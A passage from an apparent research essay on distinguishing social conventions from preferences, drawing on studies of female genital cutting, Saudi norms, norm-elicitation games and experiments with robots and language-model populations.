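Five years later, three of the same researchers showed that a mix of practices can also arise among people who all want to fit in. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, give each family its own threshold, meaning the share of other families that must have stopped cutting before it stops too. If *F*(*q*) is the share of families whose threshold is *q* or lower, and *q*ₜ is the share not cutting at time *t*, then

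$$q_{t+1} = F(q_t)$$

In an invented village of 100 families, 40 dislike cutting and will stop once 10 percent of the village has stopped. The other 60 value it and will stop only once 80 percent has. If 30 families have stopped, the rest of the 40 will stop too, but the 60 won't, so the number stays at 40. If a campaign persuades 70 families to stop, that is still too few for the 60, and the number falls back to 40. Every family would follow a large enough majority in either direction, but cutting and non-cutting families go on living next door to each other.

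A second village could have 40 families that dislike cutting and 60 that want it, with nobody caring what the neighbors do. Again, 40 families would have stopped. Villages with different mixes would have different rates, and a chart of them all could look like the one from Sudan. Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe therefore call it naive, in *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, to conclude from mixed behavior that families don't care about acting like those around them.

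A campaign that got 85 families to stop at once would end cutting in the first village, because the remaining families would follow and nobody would have a reason to start again. In the second village, families would go back to cutting as soon as the campaign ended, unless it had changed what they wanted. A campaigner couldn't tell the two villages apart from their cutting rates alone.

In *Why Do Harmful Norms Persist?*, Novak used surveys from Burkina Faso to estimate each family's threshold, the local rate of female genital cutting above which the family cuts. A family that cuts when the rate is 60 percent must have a threshold of 60 percent or less, and one that refuses at that rate must have a threshold of at least 60 percent. Together, many such bounds suggested a tipping point between 70 and 95 percent, below which the practice should keep declining. But the method also assigns thresholds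 to families that would act the same way whatever others did, zero if they would always cut and 100 percent if they never would. The bounds alone therefore can't show how many families respond to their neighbors.

### Adding what mothers want

To separate the two villages, researchers need to know what people want as well as what they do. Congdon Fors, Isaksson and Lindskog (2021), in *Harmful Norms*, used 34 surveys from 11 African countries, which recorded whether mothers favored cutting and whether their daughters had undergone it. If cutting is partly a convention, some mothers who oppose it will go along with it where it is common. The researchers derived three tests from this:

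- The local cutting rate should help to predict whether a daughter undergoes cutting, even among mothers with the same opinion.
- Behavior should be more extreme than opinion. Where 70 percent of mothers favor cutting, for instance, the rate might be 90 percent, and where 30 percent favor it, 10 percent.
- Mothers in favor should take up cutting even where it is fairly rare, while mothers against should do so mainly where it is very common.

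The local rate remained a strong predictor. The other two patterns appeared in the pooled data and in most of the countries. Congdon Fors and colleagues conclude that cutting is often partly a convention, though private opinions matter too.

A mother's stated opinion is an imperfect measure of what she wants, because she may tell an interviewer what she thinks the interviewer would like to hear. Congdon Fors and colleagues argue that their second and third tests should hold up anyway. Her opinion may also have come from growing up where cutting was normal. The researchers could check for this because some of the mothers had moved between regions. Both the rate where a mother lived now and the rate where she grew up predicted whether her daughter underwent cutting. In the driving example, only evidence from newcomers could separate the value of matching others from an internalized taste, and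 these mothers seem to have had both.

In *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026) used Sierra Leone's 2007 ban on child marriage instead of stated opinions. They assume the ban made child marriage less attractive in itself but did not directly change the value of female genital cutting. With data on 33,161 women, they estimated how much families value each practice in itself and how much its value depends on the share of others in the same region and ethnic group who follow it.

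The social part was large for cutting, at 2.46, and small for child marriage, at 0.36. The figure for cutting is in standard deviations of the random part of families' tastes. If a family had a 50 percent chance of cutting when 40 percent of its group did, that chance would rise to 89 percent if 90 percent of the group did and nothing else changed.

La Ferrara and colleagues also simulated making each practice slightly less attractive in itself, by the same amount (0.1). The table shows the resulting fall in each practice, in percentage points.

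| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Cutting** | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| **Child marriage** | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The effect on cutting quadruples because each family that stops makes it easier for others to stop. The effect on child marriage hardly grows, because families pay less attention to what others do. This fits the role of cutting in Sierra Leone as part of a girl's initiation into Bondo, a women's secret society. The estimate would be too high if something else, such as a local campaign, had changed minds across a whole region at once.

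So cutting may be largely a convention in Sierra Leone and largely a matter of private conviction in parts of Sudan. A learner that gave the practice the same label in both countries would be wrong about one of them. It might also offer people a substitute that they then found hard to give up. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, studied whether an intermediate practice in Somalia could help families abandon cutting, and found that it could become the new norm instead.

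### Private opinions and public behavior

The Somali students who planned to follow a practice they wanted abolished admitted this to a researcher. In many places people hide such opinions. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his theory, someone deciding how to act in public weighs the outcome she wants, the effect on her reputation, and the satisfaction of expressing herself honestly. If concern for reputation usually outweighs the other two, the result is pluralistic ignorance. Kuran used this theory to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

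*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports that 87 percent of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh agreed, when asked anonymously, that women should be allowed to work outside the home. An observer might have inferred that husbands wanted their wives at home, because few Saudi women worked outside the home at the time and by custom a husband had the final word on whether his wife did. The men were surveyed in sessions of about 30, and on average they guessed that only 63 percent of the others in the room would agree. Nearly three-quarters of them guessed too low.

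The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a small online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives. Six percent of the informed men's wives had had an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others.

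A gap between private opinion and public behavior could have other causes, such as a shortage of suitable jobs. The random assignment provides stronger evidence because the groups differed only in what the men believed about one another, and some men acted differently as a result. For those men, keeping a wife at home was a conditional preference.

The information changed the choice of only about nine men in every hundred, though. Twenty-three percent chose the service without being told anything, and 68 percent of the informed men still turned it down. A man can think that women in general should be allowed to work and not want his own wife to, and some of the wives may not have wanted a job. Some of the anonymous answers may also have been dishonest, although the researchers found similar support with a method that hides each person's answer even from them. A survey of research on changing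 norms that Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) co-wrote divides the value of an action into how people value it in itself, what they gain or lose materially, and how others respond. The Riyadh experiment changed only what the men believed about others, so it can isolate the third part but provides little evidence about the other two.

### Measuring the norm by itself

Researchers can also measure a norm without asking anyone what they want. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber describe a situation and ask participants to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earn money if their rating matches the most common one in the room. Someone who privately disagrees with the norm still does best by reporting it, because she expects others to report it.

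Krupka and Weber applied this to the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In their "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the decider can give some away or take some of the stranger's. She can reach the same final amounts in both, so if she cares only about who ends up with what, she should choose alike. But raters thought it worse to take the stranger's $5 than to give nothing, and a separate group of deciders was less likely to leave the stranger with nothing in the bully version. Krupka and Weber describe a decider's utility from action *a* as

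$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

Here π(*a*) is the money she keeps, *V* is how much she values it, *N*(*a*) is the rating, and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. The two versions change *N* but not π, so differences in behavior give an estimate of γ. The estimates were fairly similar across several experiments, and Krupka and Weber could use them to predict behavior in new ones.

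The method works well for measuring what a group considers appropriate, but it doesn't show why people act accordingly. A decider might leave the stranger's $5 alone because others would disapprove, or because she feels that taking it is stealing and would feel that way even if nobody else disapproved. Ratings also hide minority norms, since someone from a group with a different norm earns more by reporting the majority's.

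Bicchieri's approach is to ask people separately how many others follow a practice and how many think one should. Researchers can then change those expectations to find out whether a preference is conditional on them. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao gave deciders in a dictator game different information about earlier participants. When deciders learned that most others had been selfish but thought sharing was right, they tended to follow what the others had done.

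Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, asked 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults about both kinds of expectation. Only 6.3 percent wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law. Three-quarters thought no man in their area wanted it for his daughter, and 90 percent thought their neighbors would disapprove of a family that arranged it. By Bicchieri's definition, no social norm was sustaining cutting there.

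Seventy-eight percent of the remaining supporters also expected their neighbors to disapprove. People who want something despite expected disapproval are unlikely to want it only because others do. Their neighbors may still have influenced them, because supporters tended to cluster among people who chatted, lent one another money or respected one another. But a preference picked up from friends can be as unconditional as any other.

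The survey may have missed some supporters. Ethiopia outlawed cutting in 2005, and a 2016 study that asked indirect questions in the same population had estimated support at 22 percent. Opinion may have changed in the five or six years between the studies, but Kuran's theory suggests that some people were hiding their views. If so, the norm had reversed and now led people to hide support for cutting instead of opposition to it.

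### Could the rule have been otherwise?

Lewis's fifth condition requires that people would want to follow a different regularity if everyone else did. The psychologist Elliot Turiel found a way to ask even small children about this. Interviewers describe an act that breaks a rule and ask whether it would be all right if the school had no rule against it, or in another country where people do it. Turiel calls a rule conventional if people think its authority depends on what authorities say or what other people do, and moral if they don't. In a 1980 study by Donna Weston and Turiel, children aged 5 to 11 mostly accepted that a school could allow pupils to take off their clothes, but not that it could allow them to hit each other. Later researchers found similar distinctions in preschoolers and in many countries.

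If a learner sorted practices by asking people such questions, the results could depend on whom it asked, because people in different places disagree about which rules could be changed. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987) compared how residents of Chicago and of Bhubaneswar, India, judged 39 cases. In one, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. To the Americans, the rule against this was at most a local custom. Many of the Indian participants considered it among the worst acts on the list and thought the rule against it could not be changed.

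Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups might share a morality but hold different beliefs about the world. If people believe that eating chicken harms the dead father's soul, their rule is meant to prevent harm and belongs with the rule against hitting. This reply protects Turiel's theory, but it makes the test harder for a learner to use, because the learner has to know what a person thinks the act does before it can interpret the person's answer.

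People sometimes treat a harmless act as wrong everywhere and a harmful one as depending on the rules. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, half of them children and half from poorer backgrounds, about acts that were offensive but did no apparent harm, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Well-off adults tended to treat the acts as matters of convention or personal choice, while many poorer participants thought they were wrong everywhere, even when they agreed that nobody was hurt. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) found that people were much more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when it was permitted, than if it happened today.

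Turiel's questions also measure something slightly different from what a value learner needs to know. Burge's isolated society would answer them incorrectly about its own language. A bride may know that white wedding dresses are a custom and that red would have done as well, and still have wanted a white one since childhood. She would be right about where the practice came from, but an assistant would be wrong to infer from her answer that she didn't care about the color.

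### What data the tests need

Three of the six tests use behavior that an observer could in principle record, although female genital cutting happens in private and researchers in Sudan needed photographs and doctors to measure it. The other three tests depend on asking people questions. The most convincing results came from people who had moved, a law that had changed, or an experiment.

| Test | Data it needs | What can mislead | Does passive observation supply the data? |
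|---|---|---|---|
| **Does behavior flip when others flip?** (driving in Sweden) | The same people before and after a switch | Matching can outweigh a real taste, or circumstances can change for everyone at once | Only if a switch happens while someone is recording |
| **Do similar places settle on different practices?** (Illinois farm contracts) | Practices in many places, and other conditions that might explain them | People may have come to prefer the local practice | Partly, if the observer knows which conditions to record |
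| **Does behavior cluster at all or nothing?** (female genital cutting) | Rates in many communities, and what individuals want | Varied preferences can hide coordination | It can supply rates for visible practices, but not what people want |
| **Do private views differ from public behavior?** (Saudi husbands) | Anonymous answers, and ideally an experiment that corrects people's beliefs | People may hide their views from researchers too | No |
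| **Can the norm be measured apart from the choice?** (dictator games, Arsi Oromo survey) | Ratings of what is appropriate, and questions about what people expect of others | People may follow a norm for reasons of their own | No, though sanctions give some clues |
| **Do people think the rule could have been otherwise?** (Turiel's interviews) | Answers to hypothetical questions | People can be wrong about alternatives, or care about a rule they know is arbitrary | No |

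## Do existing AI systems confuse the two?

Engineers have built robots that follow pedestrians' conventions and language models that learn a group's rules. Some of these systems store conventions in the same place as preferences, so they could easily confuse the two. Showing that a system does confuse them requires testing it where convention and preference lead to different behavior, for example by moving a robot to a country where people pass each other on the other side.

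### Robots among pedestrians

*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) taught a robotic wheelchair how people walk around one another. The method scores every possible set of paths with a weighted sum of features such as travel time, acceleration and closeness to other people. It assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take lower-scoring paths, which is logit choice applied to everyone's paths at once. The learner adjusts the weights until the model's average for each feature matches the average in recordings of people walking.

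One feature captures the side on which people pass. As two people walk toward and then past each other, the line between them turns through about half a circle, one way if they pass on the right and the other way if they pass on the left. Let ω*ₐᵦ* be that angle for persons *a* and *b*, positive for passing on the right. Leaving out the other features, the passing feature *f* and the probability of a way of passing ψ are

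$$f(\psi) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \omega_{ab} \qquad\qquad P(\psi) \propto \exp\big(-\theta f(\psi)\big)$$

Kretzschmar and colleagues write that their model can learn "cultural preferences of passing on a specific side", which it would store in the weight θ.

Suppose 81 percent of pairs who meet head-on pass on the right. The sum counts each pair twice, so *f* is about 2π for passing on the right and −2π for passing on the left. The log-odds of passing on the right are then −4πθ, which must equal ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45. So θ is about −0.115, and the penalty for passing on the left is 1.45 higher than for passing on the right. With the same 81 percent, the driving equation becomes 1.45 = 0.62*m* + *b*. The weight is therefore consistent with a pure taste for the right (*b* = 1.45), a pure convention (*m* = 2.34) and every mixture of the two.

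The model also treats each pair as making one joint choice. This improves on the one-person learner, because the robot plans its own path together with those of the people around it. But the model does not represent what one walker would do if the other kept to the wrong side, which is the information that would separate *m* from *b*.

The main tests of the model's predictions could not reveal a misreading of θ, because a model can imitate people well without any information about why they pass on the right. Kretzschmar and colleagues used two datasets, one of 81 encounters among four people in a laboratory and one of 71 encounters at a hotel entrance. For each, they trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The model predicted paths better than competing models. When ten people watched animations of walkers, they judged 68 percent of the model's paths to be human,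 compared with 79 percent of the real ones.

In a country where people pass on the left, such a robot would at first expect them to pass on the right. It replans five times a second, so it could respond once someone stepped the other way, and the two might shuffle awkwardly instead of colliding. Peters and colleagues' robot would start without that expectation because it attributes such regularities to the equilibrium.

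An experiment with people suggests that the weight reflects a convention rather than a preference. In 2009, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had pairs of people in France walk toward each other in a narrow corridor. According to *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, 81 percent moved to the right, as did more than 95 percent of people in Switzerland who walked through a virtual version of the corridor. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality* adds that the bias does not appear when people walk around a static obstacle.

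The French walkers didn't veer right around a pillar, as they would have if they simply liked veering right. A general taste for the right is therefore unlikely, and *b* is probably near zero. If so, *m* is about 2.34, just above the threshold of 2 at which a convention can sustain itself. But a walker might have come to feel that passing *people* on the right is polite wherever she is. Watching her walk around a pillar can't test for that, but watching her in a country where people pass on the left could.

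### A rule written into the reward

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) added a convention about which side to pass on to the reward by hand. They started from an earlier system in which simulated agents learned to reach their goals quickly without colliding, each assuming that the others behaved as it did. The reward in that system did not depend on which side the agents passed on, yet two similar agents that met head-on passed on the right. They did so even when they started slightly off center, and switched to the left only when that made their paths noticeably shorter.

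These habits didn't match human ones, though. Two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The habits that appeared depended largely on the neural network's starting values and the random situations it trained on.

To obtain a rule that people would recognize, Chen and colleagues added a penalty:

$$R = R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal and penalizes collisions. The second subtracts a fixed amount whenever another agent is in a penalty zone. For oncoming agents, this zone is 1 to 4 meters ahead and up to 2 meters to the right. An agent avoids the penalty by keeping oncoming agents on its left, which means passing on the right. Similar zones apply to overtaking and crossing.

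With these zones, the agents learned the right-handed rules within 700 training episodes. Chen and colleagues then mirrored the zones and, starting from the same network, trained agents that followed left-handed rules equally well. Agents can avoid collisions under either set of rules, so passing on the right meets Lewis's condition that an alternative would have worked.

The two systems make a good test case for a value learner because their rewards are known. When similar agents meet head-on, both systems pass on the right. The earlier agent does so only because of how it expects the other agent to move, while Chen and colleagues' agent also does so to avoid a penalty. The learner might see the same paths from both, but if it inferred a preference for the right, it would be correct only about Chen and colleagues' agent.

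Chen and colleagues' design makes a convention into a preference by penalizing the agent for breaking it, but they did this knowingly and can reverse the penalty. If a learner inferred such a penalty from recordings, its designers might not notice that it needed reversing in another country. In the simulations that compare the two sets of rules, agents meet others trained on the same rules. Researchers could test how strongly an agent prefers its side by putting one right-handed agent among left-handed ones. It would adapt if the delay and risk of collision outweighed the penalty. Otherwise, it would keep to its side and get in the others' way.

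### When a norm and a preference are the same by definition

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) wanted an assistant to learn a group's unwritten norms by watching its members, instead of following rules that developers had written. They tested the idea in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

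GPT-4 played both the users and the assistant. Each user followed an instruction such as "be selfish when making offers". Fränken and colleagues treat this instruction as the user's preference, and also as the group's norm when all users share it. After each of five rounds of training, the assistant rewrote its instruction based on what the users had done. After just one revision, it matched them closely, offering nothing in selfish groups and everything in altruistic ones.

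Real players can make the same offer for different reasons. Suppose two players each have $10 to split and offer $4. The first cares only about money and expects others to reject anything lower, while the second thinks $4 is fair. If both move to a place where people accept $1, the first will cut her offer and the second won't. An assistant that had learned "offer 40 percent" would be wrong about the first player. The users in Fränken and colleagues' experiment follow fixed instructions, whatever they expect others to accept. The assistant therefore can't confuse a norm with a preference in this experiment, and its success isn't evidence that it could distinguish the two in people.

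The same definition obscures the results for mixed groups. When 80 percent of users were selfish and 20 percent altruistic, the assistant became selfish in about 80 percent of runs and altruistic in the rest. Fränken and colleagues call these mixed group norms. But a group in which some people give everything and others give nothing may have no norm about giving, only members who want different things. An assistant serving one of the altruists would then act selfishly on her behalf in most runs.

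In another test, the assistant learned from users who made selfish offers when dividing dollars, and then had to divide grams of medicine. Its offers moved strongly toward altruism, which the researchers had set as its starting point. They count this as a failure to generalize, but whether it was a mistake depends on why the users were selfish. People who keep all the money because everyone treats the game as a contest might still share medicine, while people who care only about themselves would not. The users were simulated and had no reasons that could show which case applied.

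### Newcomers that copy too much

Wynn and colleagues' experiments show AI systems confusing a group's rule with one member's habit, rather than a convention with a preference. As described earlier, newcomers to their debates copied members' quirks along with the hidden rule, even when a word limit made copying a disadvantage.

The newcomer was a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, and the two established members were copies of GPT-5-nano. They discussed 50 difficult exam questions for three rounds each. The newcomer mostly watched at first and mostly took part by the end. Newcomers that learned the rule also got more questions right. Newcomers that had only a memory of past debates stayed below 30 percent accuracy.

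Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

- The editor rewrites the message to resemble the members' conversations.
- It writes down the rule it has inferred and then applies it.
- It keeps track of what each member seems to believe and enforce.
- It compares messages that members accepted with messages they refused.

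The first design, which never states a rule, worked best, with newcomers following the rule 61 percent of the time on average. Across designs, newcomers followed rules to insert a symbol or set phrase 61 percent of the time, but rules to use a word an exact number of times only 17 percent. With one editing model, newcomers learned to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2 percent. The two rules are equally simple, so the editor's success seems to have depended partly on which patterns its model produces easily.

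Some editors also wrote members' quirks into their descriptions of the rule. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt symbol, but the editor wrote that every response must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the rule was to include a star, and the editor wrote down only "velmish". Setups that followed the real rule more often also tended to copy more quirks. Many setups copied quirks more often than they followed the rule, and editors that described the rule more accurately did not reliably copy quirks less.

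Comparing the members should have helped. Each quirk belonged to an individual member, so an editor could have noticed that another member took full part in the debate without it. The calculation with the returned trays relies on this kind of comparison, which the editors did not make reliably.

The editors treated something one member did as something the group required. An assistant that made the same error with people would mistake a colleague's taste for an office rule. But the members in the experiment had no tastes. They wrote "velmish" because the researchers had set them up to, so the experiment can't show whether a model would recognize that someone wants to do something. The real rule also differed from a convention like driving on the right, because the refusals were a member's only reason to follow it.

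### Running history again

Researchers can erase every memory in a population of language models and start over to see whether the same convention forms again. Nobody can run that test on Sweden to see whether the country would start out driving on the left again.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game to study how conventions form among language models. Each population had 24 copies of one model. At each step, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five encounters, and its instructions mentioned only one partner, not a population. With all four models tested, from the Llama and Claude families, every copy eventually used the same letter. Populations of 200 also reached agreement,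 as did populations that chose among 26 letters.

Different runs ended on different letters, so these agents had no built-in preference strong enough to determine the outcome. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, however, populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before interacting with anyone. In both cases, an observer of just one run would have seen everyone using one letter.

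Reruns improve on the comparison of two towns, which worked only if people in both had the same tastes. Every run uses copies of the same model, so the agents have identical built-in tendencies. They also start with empty memories, so they can't have come to like the letter an earlier population used.

The less obvious biases appeared when agents had only two letters to choose from, Q and M. New Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet their populations tended to settle on M. Agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many encounters, this difference tilted whole populations toward M.

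Testing agents one at a time, before they had interacted with other agents, would not have revealed this bias. Similarly, a driver asked which side of an empty road she prefers to drive on may honestly say she doesn't mind, yet she may still respond differently to near misses on the left and on the right.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that had settled on Q switched to M without any such agents. Agents drifted away from Q even when they had seen only Q in their last five encounters, so for Llama 3.1, Q isn't the workable alternative that Lewis's fifth condition requires.

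### Did the models already know the game?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes two objections. One is that the simulation's code makes agents discard all words except the matching one after a match, so their repeating it is trivial. The other is that language models were trained on text about coordination games and may just be reproducing it. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the game's instructions, ten times each, and asked whether they recognized the setup. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the matching word. Fewer predicted how the game would end.

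In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) say that the first rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike, so it can't explain why some words win more often. On the second objection, they found that every model they asked thought it was playing against a single opponent. If agents had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Agents reciting the textbook strategy would also have kept an established letter instead of giving in to a minority.

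The reply shows that the agents weren't following a memorized script to a known outcome. But they may still have used what they learned about coordination from human text, since a model that has learned it should match its partner can also adapt when partners change. So there is only weak evidence that language models would invent conventions without having learned about them from people.

This matters less for separating conventions from built-in biases. A game theory textbook explains why players should match, but not whether to match on Q or M. The bias toward M may well come from training, in which case it is a built-in bias of the kind reruns can detect.

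### When every rerun ends the same way

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the population in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "her" and "his". An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 states, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without running the models again.

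Populations of 24 agents sometimes amplified a bias that individual agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a bias that individual agents lacked. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favored "gay". Individual agents of all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

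Larger populations made more predictable choices. Given "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 63 percent of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72, 98 and 100 percent as the population grew. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases the populations did not reach agreement, as when large Llama populations had to choose between "old" and "young".

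Flint and colleagues explain that chance decides the outcome in a small population, because a few lucky early matches can spread to everyone. In a large population, such accidents average out and even a slight bias decides the outcome. The driving example shows how slight that bias can be. Suppose matching is worth *m* = 4.69, each driver first picks a side by tossing a coin, and the town then moves to the nearest stable pattern. The last three columns show how often the town ends up on the left.

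| Liking for the right (*b*) | Share who would keep right if others were evenly split | 100 drivers | 1,000 drivers | 10,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 38% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

With *b* = 0.1, the town settles on the left only if fewer than about 48 percent of drivers start on the right. That happens often among 100 drivers and almost never among 10,000. Someone who reran only the large town would see it settle on the right almost every time and might conclude that drivers strongly prefer the right, when they hardly prefer it at all. Rerunning small populations reveals more about the strength of a bias, because they sometimes settle against a weak one.

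Every rerun can produce the same result without any bias. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of trading firms that compete to react to prices first. One dedicated cable cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Every such market pushes firms toward the fastest speed technology allows, whether or not anyone likes speed. By contrast, when researchers ran the same price-setting algorithms 1,000 times, the algorithms settled on different prices from run to run.

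Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a regularity in a group of people, animals or machines is a norm. First, members' behavior has to become more alike. Second, the regularity has to depend, now or in the group's past, on members' ability to reward or punish one another. Third, the group has to be able to settle on something else when researchers rerun it under similar conditions. By these tests, the letters in the original naming game are norms, though they pass the third test only weakly because some letters won so often. The words in Flint and colleagues' largest populations are not norms, because every population that agrees chooses the same one.

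Anagnou and Salge explicitly exclude alternatives that are stable but never reached, so whether a group has a norm can depend on its size. In the table, drivers with *b* = 0.1 would have a norm in a town of 100 but not, for practical purposes, in a town of 10,000, although each driver wants the same thing in both. On Lewis's account, the two towns are alike, because 99 percent of these drivers would keep left if everyone else did, whether or not the town would ever have reached that pattern by itself.

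Their criterion is better for predicting what a new population will do, while Lewis's is better for deciding whether a group would mind a change, which an assistant or a planner needs to know. Moving these drivers to the left side of the road would leave each of them only about 0.1 worse off, no matter how many times the town had chosen the right.

Anagnou and Salge also point out that the researchers gave the models a reason to match by awarding points for it. The naming game therefore can't show which conventions language models would form around goals they acquired in training. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying logs from AI systems already in use, with some of the channels between agents cut, and checking whether a shared habit persists.

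Researchers could also use populations like these to test value learners directly. They could show a learner one finished run, ask it which word the next population will choose and how easily a minority could change that choice, and then run the experiment to check its answers. Flint and colleagues' simulations include no such learner, so they show how an observer could mistake a convention for a preference, but not that an AI system has done so.
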